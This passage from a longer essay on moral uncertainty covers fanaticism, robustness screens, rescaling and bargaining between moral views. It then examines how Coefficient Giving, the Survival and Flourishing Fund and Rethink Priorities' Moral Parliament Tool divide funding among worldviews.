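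All of these sums assume that the planner can compare stakes between views. One way to compare them is to use a choice that matters equally on two views as the unit. MacAskill and colleagues show that one version of this idea fails because different cases give different exchange rates. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and suppose that a prioritarian values a life of n years at √n. If a rescued 16-year-old will live to 25, the rescue is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, which suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. If a rescued 64-year-old will live to 73, the rescue is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, which suggests a rate of about 17 to one.

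MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there is a scale of choiceworthiness independent of any particular theory, and that the same theory can come in versions with higher or lower stakes. Someone who used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare, and now thinks they are equal, might have decided that animals matter more or that humans matter less. Both conclusions rank every act the same way, but more is at stake if animals matter more. Baker points out that this makes fanaticism harder to escape. A version of a theory with a million times the stakes gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons, so there is hardly any way to rule it out.

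MacAskill and colleagues accept that high-stakes views can outweigh the rest. They compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only people who already exist. About 7 billion people were alive when they wrote, and they put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. If a present person has the same value on both views, total utilitarianism determines almost any decision that affects the long-term future, even at very low credence. They see nothing wrong with this in principle. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have outweighed everything else in the decision, and nobody would call that a reason to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad. The comparison is fair, but the physicists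 could show by calculation that the probability was much lower, and nobody knows how to do that for a moral view.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on any particular way of comparing stakes. Suppose every view in which a planner has credence ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the planner. Suppose also that the planner prefers A to B whenever A is at least as good on every view and better on one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the views' utility functions:

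u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight α is positive. If utility has no upper limit on even one of the views, it has no upper limit for the planner, who must therefore be fanatical. A smaller weight only means that the prize has to be larger.

### Remedies and their costs

A limit on value would deal with both of MacAskill's gambles. He thought any plausible limit would be low by cosmic standards, and that Common-sense Eutopia would be more than halfway to it. No society could then be twice as good, so a 10% chance of a larger one would be worth less than 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 times as much as Common-sense Eutopia. Andreas Mogensen added that the axioms of expected utility theory require a limit once they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

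But if value has a limit, even a vast number of extra happy years counts for almost nothing near it. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a coin is tossed. On heads, option A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and option B gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. The value of helping people today could also depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies. St Jules worried that if each additional being matters less, people will favour those whose moral status they are surest of, which would presumably count against animals and AI systems. And as Baker notes, the remedy works only if value has a limit on every view in which the planner has any credence.

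The planner could instead be risk-averse about choiceworthiness itself. In Baker's example, a moderate option is worth 10 on a moderate view and 5 on a fanatical one, while a long shot is worth 5 and 1,000,000. With a credence of 0.00001 in the fanatical view, the long shot has the higher expected value, about 15 to 10. Baker then converts each value x into a utility of 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays below 100, and the moderate option comes out ahead by about 10 to 5. This method has a drawback when more than one view has high stakes. If 100,000 is at stake on a view with 49% credence and 10,000 on a view with 51%, both convert to about 100, so the planner follows the second view even though ten times as much is at stake on the first. The planner may also be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate in morality, and that uncertainty raises the original problem again at a higher level.

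Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, which rules out the 1-in-10²² gamble but not the 10% one. This approach also makes the exact threshold matter far too much. Beckstead and Thomas show that a one-in-a-trillion difference in probability could make creating a single life at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

Another remedy is to rescale the views. For theories that share no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues suggest stretching or compressing each theory's values until they have a variance of 1 across the available options. When there are only two options, the gap between them becomes 2 on every view, so the planner chooses the option with more credence behind it. This stops the 1% view from deciding the outcome, but it also means the planner would go ahead with an act that is a terrible wrong on a view with 49% credence. Baker imagines someone with equal credence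 in Peter Singer's demanding account of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. After rescaling, the two have equal influence over how this person spends their time and money.

Rescaling can also make the choice depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose A is one point better than B on view 1, which has 55% credence, and one point worse on view 2, which has 45%, so A wins. If we add an option C that is ten points worse than B on view 1 and equal to A on view 2, the values on view 1 become more spread out. Rescaling then shrinks the gap between A and B on view 1 to about 0.2, while the gap on view 2 is about 2.1, so B wins.

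Bargaining between views also limits the influence of high stakes. One standard formula, the Nash solution, scores each option by taking each view's gain over the outcome without a deal, raising it to the power of the credence in that view, and multiplying the results. Multiplying all the gains on one view by a million raises every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. If Baker's fanatical view had 1% credence and no deal were worth zero, the moderate option would score 10^0.99 × 5^0.01 ≈ 9.9 and the long shot 5^0.99 × 1,000,000^0.01 ≈ 5.6. For the long shot to score higher, it would have to be nearly 10³⁰ times as good as the moderate option on the fanatical view.

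Like rescaling, this formula can't reflect that more is at stake on one view than on another. The outcome also depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If everything would stay as it is, a deal has to be an improvement according to every view, which is almost the same requirement as the robustness screen.

### From shield to veto

The screen uses only whether an intervention is good or bad on each view, so higher stakes give a view no extra influence. With Common-sense Eutopia as the baseline, MacAskill's 10% gamble is good on a total utilitarian view and bad on a person-affecting one, because it would probably kill everyone alive. The screen therefore rejects the gamble if the menu of views includes both, but passes it if the menu has only total utilitarian views, because the screen doesn't correct any view's attitude to risk.

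The planner also needs a way to choose among the projects that pass. If they use expected choiceworthiness, the view with the highest stakes may still determine the choice. The planner might then miss a large gain on the views they find most credible, but the chosen project would at least be better than the baseline on all of them. Neither expected choiceworthiness alone nor rescaling offers this protection.

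The screen's weakness is that it gives every view considered a veto, however low that view's credence. A view with one-in-a-billion credence can block a project that is enormously good according to all the others.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a project would halve it. If the moral views considered include one on which extinction is welcome, the project fails the robustness screen and the risk stays at 20%. The screen also blocks attempts to raise the risk, since these would be bad on other views. But vetoing the project still leaves people who welcome extinction with the 20% chance they would have if everyone else did nothing.

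Agreement among moral views is a much better reason to act than disagreement is to do nothing. Under Beckstead and Thomas's condition, a planner should prefer an option that is at least as good on every view and better on at least one, but the condition doesn't cover cases where the views conflict. The screen adds that the planner should keep to the baseline in those cases. Avoiding fanaticism doesn't require this addition, because a planner can prevent one extreme view from dictating what to do without giving it a veto.

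### Weaker rules

A planner could ignore moral views with a credence below, say, 5%. A pro-extinctionist view with 1% credence then could not block a project, and a view with 1% credence and a million times the usual stakes could not determine the choice. But the result would depend on how the planner divides up views. Pro-extinctionism with 8% credence could block a project as a single view, but not if the planner split it into two variants with 4% each. A better rule would be to block a project if the total credence in all the views on which it does harm reaches 5%.

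A threshold of either kind ignores how bad the harm is. It removes the veto from a 1% view on which extinction is good, but also from a 1% view on which training AI systems amounts to torture. Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere illustrates how an unlikely possibility can be the one that most needs attention.

Alternatively, the planner could limit how bad a project may be on any view. In the earlier three-intervention example, A was worth 100 on view 1 and −5 on view 2, so it failed the screen. A would pass if the planner tolerated losses of up to 10 on view 2. The limit can't be a single number on a common scale, since multiplying view 2's stakes by a million would turn −5 into −5,000,000. The planner could instead set a limit for each view, such as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst available options on that view. This rule removes vetoes over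 small losses, but not a pro-extinctionist view's veto on preventing extinction. On that view, preventing extinction is among the worst things anyone could do, so the loss would exceed any reasonable limit.

A rule that combines the two would block a project only if views with a total credence of at least 5% count it as seriously harmful. The table compares the rules in three cases, assuming that other views count the gamble as disastrous and strongly favour the other two projects.

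| Rule | Gamble that is hugely good on a 1% view | Extinction safeguard that is very bad on a 1% view | Project that is slightly bad on a 10% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Allowed if the stakes are high enough | Depends on the stakes | Allowed |
| Full screen | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5% credence threshold | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Limit on losses | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
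| Threshold and limit together | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The combined rule handles all three cases sensibly, so a planner can keep most of the protection without rejecting every intervention that an extreme view opposes. But someone with 10% credence in negative utilitarianism might still have to reject work to prevent extinction. The planner also has to supply credences and estimates of harm, which the original screen did not require. They could instead use the credences to divide the budget proportionally, so that a view with 1% credence would not affect how the other 99% is spent.

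## Two funders that divide money among moral outlooks

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, divides its budget roughly by moral outlook. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has people with different values each recommend grants. Neither funder requires every outlook to approve a grant, so their records give some idea of which grants a robustness screen would have blocked.

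### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews. One prioritizes measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people. Another focuses on unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm, and AI safety grants fall under it. A third favors compounding improvements in science and technology, and the fourth extends moral concern to animals. Coefficient considers all four plausible and none clearly better than the rest, so it funds work under each. The list is not exhaustive, and all four worldviews assume that a funder should maximize its impact, which people in some moral traditions would question.

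Coefficient generally bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview overall, without converting results into a common unit. It says it has no precise formula for this, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a change in spending reflects a change in Coefficient's judgment of credibility or something else, such as a run of good applications.

An AI grant therefore needs to look good only from the worldview whose budget funds it. Nobody has to show that it would also help animals or speed up science, as they would if every grant had to look good from all four worldviews.

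Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. An outside digest, *ai safety funder bulletin*, puts the 2025 figure at $400 million. It adds up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, so it may include work that Coefficient's own figure leaves out.

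Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and about a third went to AI safety. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people, announced that Coefficient had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. Coefficient approved almost as much, $160 million, in a single AI grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

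### Reasons for dividing the money

Coefficient first presents the case against its own policy. With perfect information, one worldview might turn out to lead to far better grants than the others, and then it should get all the money. Investors spread their money partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropists face nothing like bankruptcy, so they can gamble on their best guess.

Its main reply is that the worldviews may have no common scale, a problem more data wouldn't solve. Coefficient doesn't think a common currency, such as the value of saving a human life today, would solve it either. It admits this position is controversial in philosophy, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" as a result.

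How much a worldview loses when the budget is divided depends on how quickly grants get worse as a funder spends more. Suppose a worldview gets a quarter of the budget. If the last dollar does as much good as the first, that share achieves a quarter of what the whole budget could have achieved by the worldview's own standard. But suppose ten times the money achieves only twice as much. Value then grows roughly with the 0.3 power of spending, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2, and a quarter of the budget achieves 0.25^0.3, or about 66%, of what the whole budget would. Four worldviews with equal shares would each lose about a third of what the whole budget could achieve for them, rather than three quarters.

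When returns fall this fast, even a funder with a common scale would usually divide the money, because the best opportunities in any one area soon run out. Coefficient also makes this argument, but says it is weaker if one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest. The recent growth in AI safety weakens the argument too. If Coefficient can commit $352 million in a month and still find grants it is excited about, returns in this area are probably falling more slowly than when the field was small.

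Coefficient also argues that working on several causes makes it better able to change its mind. Its history with AI illustrates this. It began funding the field in 2015, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. Berger spent most of those years working on global health and wellbeing and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. If the organisation had allocated all its money according to a single best guess like Berger's, it might never have made the AI grants.

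Parts of Berger's letter are hard to reconcile with the claim that worldviews have no common scale. Berger writes that the organisation has tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar within cause areas and sometimes across them. This raises no problem when the causes can be compared within one worldview, but Berger also mentions zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews. Whoever makes those decisions implicitly chooses an exchange rate between the worldviews.

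### Dividing to avoid a large mistake

A statistical argument also supports dividing money, but it works only if the funder gives up maximising expected value. Suppose a dollar does between 0 and 30 units of good in cause A and between 0 and 10 in cause B. The funder doesn't know the true values, and returns don't diminish. If the average is 15 for A and 5 for B, a funder who maximises expected value gives everything to A, because each dollar moved to B loses 10 units of good on average, however many have already moved.

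Now suppose the funder wants to limit regret, meaning the gap between what the money achieved and what it could have achieved. Let w be the share that goes to A. If A is worthless and B is worth 10, the regret is 10w per dollar. If B is worthless and A is worth 30, the regret is 30(1 − w). The worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at w = 75%, where it is 7.5. Giving everything to A risks a regret of 10, and an even split risks 15.

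So a funder who wants to avoid the largest mistake should divide the money in proportion to the upper limits, here three to one. But those limits are little more than guesses. If the funder decides that A could be worth 90 instead of 30, A's share rises from 75% to 90%. Even under this cautious rule, a worldview with enormous possible stakes can get most of the budget.

A funder who dislikes risk would also tend to divide the money, but that attitude is harder to defend when the money is for other people. If the choice is between a 60% chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss, a sufficiently risk-averse funder picks the certain option. Yet both people would prefer the gamble, because it gives each a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%. The lack of a common scale is the most convincing of these defences, because it doesn't depend on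 invented limits or on a dislike of risk that the beneficiaries may not share.

### Fixed budgets and inconsistent exchange rates

Separate budgets can waste money even by the standards of the worldviews they are meant to serve. Nuno Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year, even though the best opportunities vary from year to year.

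This example has two budgets, one for AI safety and one for animals. The table shows how much good the last $1 million does in each area, in that area's own units. The example assumes that another $1 million would do about as much good as the last.

| | AI safety | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 2 |

In year 1, the funder keeps $1 million in AI safety, where it buys 2 units, although it would buy 6 units for animals. This makes sense only if one AI unit is worth at least three animal units. In year 2, the funder keeps $1 million in the animal budget, which makes sense only if one AI unit is worth at most a third of an animal unit. The two conditions can't both hold unless the funder's values have changed.

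Suppose the AI team hands over $1 million in year 1 and gets it back in year 2. AI safety loses 2 units and then gains 6, while animals gain 6 and then lose 2. Both areas end up 4 units ahead, and nobody has to decide how many animal units an AI unit is worth.

Richard Ngo replied to Sempere that this problem has little to do with worldviews. A funder with a single worldview would have the same problem if it fixed its spending each year, and the remedy is to let each team save and borrow. In the example, the AI team could save $1 million in year 1 and spend it in year 2, and the animal team could borrow $1 million from its year 2 budget to spend in year 1. Each would gain the same 4 units without a deal. Ngo seems right about swaps of this kind, and his remedy requires only that the funder has money in reserve.

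Sempere accepted the point about saving and borrowing but still disliked leaving exchange rates to chance. Under separate budgets, a funder might value a salmon at 0.01% of a human at one time and 10% at another. If only one koala were left in the world, the whole animal budget would go to it.

Michael St Jules, who proposed the hedged portfolios described earlier, answered that this confuses causes with worldviews. People who hold an animal-inclusive worldview also care about humans, and their view of how much a salmon matters doesn't change when salmon become rarer. They would spend their budget on people if that did more good by their own standard. Coefficient's animal-inclusive worldview doesn't count only animals, so the koala would get no special treatment. But its worldviews still differ on how much the salmon matters, and someone still has to decide how much money to allocate to each.

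Sempere would rather the funder work out how much it values different outcomes and then try to equalise returns across them. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one source, and Sempere found it hard to believe that a single donor wanted to pass up gains for both sides. St Jules objected that this assumes the donor already has one coherent set of values. A person can be torn between moral views just as a group can. Sempere conceded that estimates for speculative work on the far future were very rudimentary, which makes the proposal especially hard to apply to AI.

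*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) describes a similar attempt. The research organisation's new fund pools donations and allocates them across global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, aiming for wherever another dollar is likely to do the most good overall. It models moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much to discount the future. Donors can dispute these numbers, but an explicit moral weight is easier to argue about than one implied by the size of two budgets.

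### Loans between worldviews

A funder that starts with proportional budgets may not end up with proportional spending. Rethink Priorities' *Bargaining among worldviews* explores why. Loans are a simple example. Suppose an AI safety team and a global health team each control $100 million a year. The AI team thinks a dollar now is worth two dollars in five years, because decisions made soon will matter most. The health team is indifferent between spending now and later.

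If the AI team borrows $50 million from the health team now and repays $75 million in five years, both sides gain. The AI team values that repayment at only $37.5 million today, and the health team ends up with $25 million more than it lent. This year the AI team spends $150 million and the health team $50 million, even though the funder finds the two worldviews equally credible. Someone who saw only this year's grants would conclude that the funder strongly favours AI.

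Ngo warned that if people who worry about AI become more alarmed every year, they may keep taking such loans and promising to repay them once they are less worried. The health team has its own budget partly in case the AI team is completely wrong, and open-ended loans would remove that protection. Ngo suggested that the borrowers make concrete predictions about what would make them more or less alarmed, but noted that this would take a lot of new intellectual work.

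This matters for a funder like Coefficient, whose AI safety commitments are set to almost triple in a year. It is also expanding its giving to global health and farm animals, so the increase in AI spending needn't come at their expense. If those other budgets stopped growing, the people running them would have good reason to ask what evidence would lead Coefficient to cut AI spending.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

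The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides influence among people instead of abstract worldviews. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how twelve grant evaluators, called recommenders, used its S-process (short for "simulation process") in 2025. Each recommender specifies a marginal utility function for every application, which states how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The recommenders discuss and revise these functions during the round.

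Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to organisation X is worth 10 points and that the value falls steadily to zero at $500,000. For organisation Y, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. If the recommender controls $400,000 and always gives the next dollar wherever it is worth most, X gets $300,000 and Y gets $100,000, at which point another dollar to either is worth 4 points. With only $200,000 to spend, the recommender would give it all to X, despite thinking well of Y, because the last dollar to X would still be worth as much as the first dollar to Y.

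Tallinn has similar functions for how much to defer to each recommender. Software uses all these functions to simulate different ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The fund says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about, which is close to the opposite of a robustness screen.

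In 2024 the fund added two tracks, each with recommenders it chose for their commitment to a particular value. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances, and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund regards the two values as compatible but thinks today's politics associates one with the left and the other with the right. A bipartisan consensus may therefore under-represent both, even if everyone would benefit from them.

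This is a useful argument against using agreement among people to test moral robustness. A project could be good on every moral view and still lack general support because people associate it with their opponents. The argument is weaker against a screen that checks projects against each moral view directly, although in practice someone still has to speak for each view and may make the same political associations.

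### What a unanimity rule would have blocked

Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, some of which depends on recipients raising matching funds. The published results show how much came from each track and how many of the 88 listed projects each supported. The "synthetic mean" is a simulated recommender that averages the functions of all twelve people, giving each equal influence.

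| Track | Recommenders | Expected budget | Recommended | Projects supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | 60 |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | 71 |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | 21 |
| Synthetic mean | none | none | $3.58m | 31 |

The tracks often disagreed about where the money should go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence, received $1.561 million from the Freedom track, $46,000 from the Main track and nothing from the Fairness track. The Main figure may be weak evidence of what most of that track's members thought, because two of its six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, are MIRI's chief executive and president and presumably recused themselves.

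Suppose Tallinn had funded only projects that received money from all three tracks. Nine would have remained:

- FAR.AI ($919,000)
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000)
- the Oxford China Policy Lab ($719,000)
- CivAI ($600,000)
- METR ($548,000)
- the Secure AI Project ($383,000)
- Forethought ($103,000)
- a University of Toronto research group ($101,000)
- the Mindstream Project ($100,000)

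Together the nine projects received $4.26 million, or 12% of the total. About $1.36 million of that came from the synthetic mean, so the three tracks gave them only $2.90 million. All eight projects with recommendations above $1 million would have failed, because the Fairness track gave them nothing.

Most of the drop comes from the Fairness track. If only Main and Freedom had needed to agree, 46 projects and $25.9 million would have remained, about 75% of the total. Requiring Fairness to agree as well cuts this to 12%. Some of the nine remaining projects barely passed. CivAI, for example, qualified because the Fairness track contributed $5,000 of its $600,000.

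But recommenders may give nothing to a project they like because they run out of money before they reach it, as with organisation Y, and the Fairness track had much less money than the other two. The Centre for the Governance of AI is a likely example. It received nothing from the Main track but $431,000 from the synthetic mean, which suggests that at least some recommenders outside the Fairness track rated it quite highly.

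The closest thing to a negative verdict in the results is a mark on projects that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. Only two projects have this mark, and both were still recommended for money: Zig Zag Technology for $30,000 despite one objection, and Ovelle Bio for $667,000 despite at least two.

| Condition for funding | Projects left | Money left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publicly objected | 86 | $33.6m | 98% |
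| Main and Freedom both gave money | 46 | $25.9m | 75% |
| All three tracks gave money | 9 | $4.26m | 12% |

A screen that blocked only projects some recommender considered harmful would probably have kept far more than 12% of the money. It might have kept less than 98%, since people may have private doubts they don't want to publish. The unanimity figure is therefore better evidence of how much funding is lost by requiring everyone's active support than of how much is lost by avoiding harm.

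The tracks also represent moral views imperfectly, because recommenders could support any eligible application, and the fund says they gave substantially across tracks. Applications that targeted freedom received $11.82 million from all sources. This is more than $2 million less than the Freedom recommenders gave away, so at least that much of their money must have gone to applications that hadn't targeted freedom. Applications that targeted fairness received $14.31 million, of which the Fairness recommenders could have supplied at most $1.80 million.

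Under a unanimity rule, the other 88% of the money would still have been available. Tallinn could have kept it for a later round or given the nine projects about eight times as much, though they might have struggled to use the increase well. Projects with broad appeal also tend to have other donors. FAR.AI, the largest of the nine, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) commitments made during 2025 by Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several others. The $919,000 from this round was at most about 3% of that total. Extra money for such a project may achieve less than the same amount given to one that only a few people want to support.

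In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. It hoped to reach projects that earlier rounds might not have supported. It planned to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November, but none appear to be public as of early December.

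### Shared favourites and conflicting grants

A funder that divides its money doesn't have to look for projects that everyone supports. A project like MIRI can get more than $1.5 million because a few people strongly support it, and nobody has to agree on a common scale or persuade the sceptics first.

Separate budgets can neglect a project that everyone likes but nobody ranks first. If twelve people each spend their whole share on a different favourite, a project that all twelve rank second gets nothing. The synthetic mean partly corrects for this by giving money according to everyone's average judgment.

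A project that several funders want to support may also get too little money because each waits for another to pay. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026 with technology developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, addresses this by splitting a shared project's cost in proportion to how much each funder gives in that round. This makes broadly supported projects easier to fund without requiring every project to have broad support.

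More seriously, two budgets may pay for work that cancels out. The health budget might fund a programme like the one in St Jules's example, while the animal budget pays to offset the harm that programme does to farmed animals. Coefficient's support for faster scientific progress could bring forward some of the technologies that its catastrophic risk team worries about.

Suppose a science team funds a project worth +8 on its own worldview and −6 on the risk team's, and the risk team funds one worth +8 on its own worldview and −6 on the science team's. Each worldview gains 2 overall. A robustness screen would have blocked both projects, and if each team had instead spent its budget on something worth +3 on both worldviews, each worldview would have gained 6. If each project were worth −9 on the other worldview instead of −6, both worldviews would end up at −1, worse than if the funder had spent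 nothing.

The teams can avoid this only if they examine each other's grants and are willing to change their own. Coefficient judges each worldview by its own standards, which gives them little reason to do so. The Survival and Flourishing Fund at least lets recommenders read each other's evaluations and object in public, but an objection doesn't stop a grant. Ovelle Bio, for example, got $667,000 despite an objection.

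## How a moral parliament counts moral views

Anyone who divides money or influence among moral views has to decide how many views there are. Suppose Coefficient Giving gave its four worldviews equal shares, then split the animal-inclusive one into a version that counts insects and a version that doesn't. With equal shares for all five, spending on animals could rise from 25% of the budget to 40%, even though nobody had become more concerned about animals. Philosophers use the term "theory individuation" for the problem of deciding when two similar moral positions count as one view or two.

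The problem comes up repeatedly in the Moral Parliament Tool, software that Rethink Priorities released in 2024. Users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates who represent moral views, and the delegates decide how to spend a charitable budget. Rethink Priorities later let users add their own views and projects.

### Building a parliament

A worldview in the tool is a set of moral commitments plus an attitude to risk. The user sets weights between 0 and 1 for humans and various kinds of animals, for future people relative to present ones, for creating good things relative to preventing bad ones, and for values such as pleasure, flourishing or justice. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, values only justice and equity, and is strongly averse to risk. Factual beliefs go into the project descriptions.

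The original tool has 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a "scale", meaning how much good it would probably do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who valued all its effects. The user also enters the chances that it will fail, backfire or do far better than expected, and what share of the benefits goes to each group. Suppose 90% goes to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Under a worldview that gives humans a weight of 1 and those animals a weight of 0.5, 0.9 + 0.05 = 95% of the benefits count in this category, compared with 90% for the Kantian. The tool combines the categories with the scale and the risks to score each project under each worldview.

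The tool's weights never fall below zero, so it can score a successful project as worthless on a worldview but never as bad. It counts harm only through the chance that a project backfires. Anyone who used these scores to screen projects for robustness would therefore miss some objections. For example, a pro-extinctionist view holds that saving humanity is bad, but the tool could score it no lower than worthless.

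Users then assign delegates in proportion to their credences. Someone evenly torn between Kantianism and common sense might give each ten delegates. Finally, users pick one of eight decision rules. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues sort these rules into voting methods, bargaining methods and formulas for combining scores.

The rule closest to the robustness screen is maximin, which picks the allocation that scores highest on whichever worldview it satisfies least. Like the screen, it ignores how many delegates a worldview has, but it applies to whole budgets rather than single projects. In the earlier example with two views, project A was worth 100 and −5, B was worth 10 and 2, and C was worth −10 and 20. The screen passes only B. Maximin puts about 22% of the money into A and 78% into C, which is worth 14.4 on each view. Unlike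 the screen, maximin needs a common scale for comparing the views. Multiplying every value on the second view by a thousand would raise A's share to about 80%.

### One parliament, several budgets

To show how much the rule matters, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, and a quarter of those leaned towards negative utilitarianism. The model parliament therefore gave two thirds of its seats to utilitarians of various kinds, with the same share of negative utilitarians among them. It chose among three projects in global health, three in animal welfare and three that reduce catastrophic risks.

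| Rule | How the parliament decides | What it funds |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Catastrophic risk projects |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Maximises the average score, weighted by delegates | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Delegates rank the projects and one wins | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve any allocation that scores above a threshold | A mix, with little for standard global health work |
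| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share of the budget | A very wide mix |
| Nash bargaining | Worldviews can also make deals over their shares | Much the same wide mix |

The delegates and projects are the same in every row. AI gets a large share under expected choiceworthiness, because it scores very high under a few worldviews, but it gets nothing under ranked choice. Under a full robustness screen, the negative utilitarians, who hold about a sixth of the seats, could block any project whose main effect is to prevent extinction.

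The first row also depends on how Rethink Priorities divided the utilitarians. It gave the most delegates to two similar theories that count present and future individuals equally, and fewer to person-affecting, risk-averse and short-termist versions. Egalitarianism also had many delegates, because it stood in for people whose main concern is animals. If Rethink Priorities had split the utilitarians among enough variants, egalitarianism could have become the largest worldview, and My Favourite Theory would then have followed egalitarianism without any delegate changing their mind.

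Factual assumptions can matter just as much. One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Even so, it does poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting when every worldview has the same number of delegates. If its scale is made ten times larger, it does well under the first two but still not under approval voting. A larger future makes no difference to a person-affecting delegate, so the change has less effect under a rule that favors broad approval.

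Rethink Priorities acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. Its researchers struggled to agree on parameters and often found several plausible ways to represent the same worldview. They doubted that the scores suit duty-based ethics, which may depend more on whether an act is permissible than on how much value it produces. They also chose default scales that made the worldviews rank projects in intuitive ways, so those rankings aren't independent evidence. The comparison between rules is more informative because it holds the parameters fixed.

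A moral parliament doesn't tell users which rule to choose. In *AMA*, an online question session with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, one team member answered that the choice depends on what kind of community people want to be and which democratic ideals should govern its decisions. That answer makes sense for a group of donors, but it is less helpful for one person torn between moral theories, since a theory has no right to a vote.

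### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) publicly called it "a kind of metaphor" that was probably not exactly correct. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes his illustration of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person's parliament would mostly choose selfish actions but make concessions where utilitarians see the most at stake, perhaps by having the person donate part of their income to research on existential risk.

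Newberry and Ord turned the moral parliament from a metaphor into a procedure. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party could win such a lottery, so a majority has a reason to offer it something. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This would fail in a real parliament because members would soon notice, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find out.

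In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that counts vertebrates but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Under the theory she finds most likely, she should choose the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

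Two of Kira's theories are versions of utilitarianism that count animals. If she merged them, they would tie with the human-centred version at 40% each. But they disagree about clams, so merging them would hide a question she needs to answer before she orders.

### When one view becomes two

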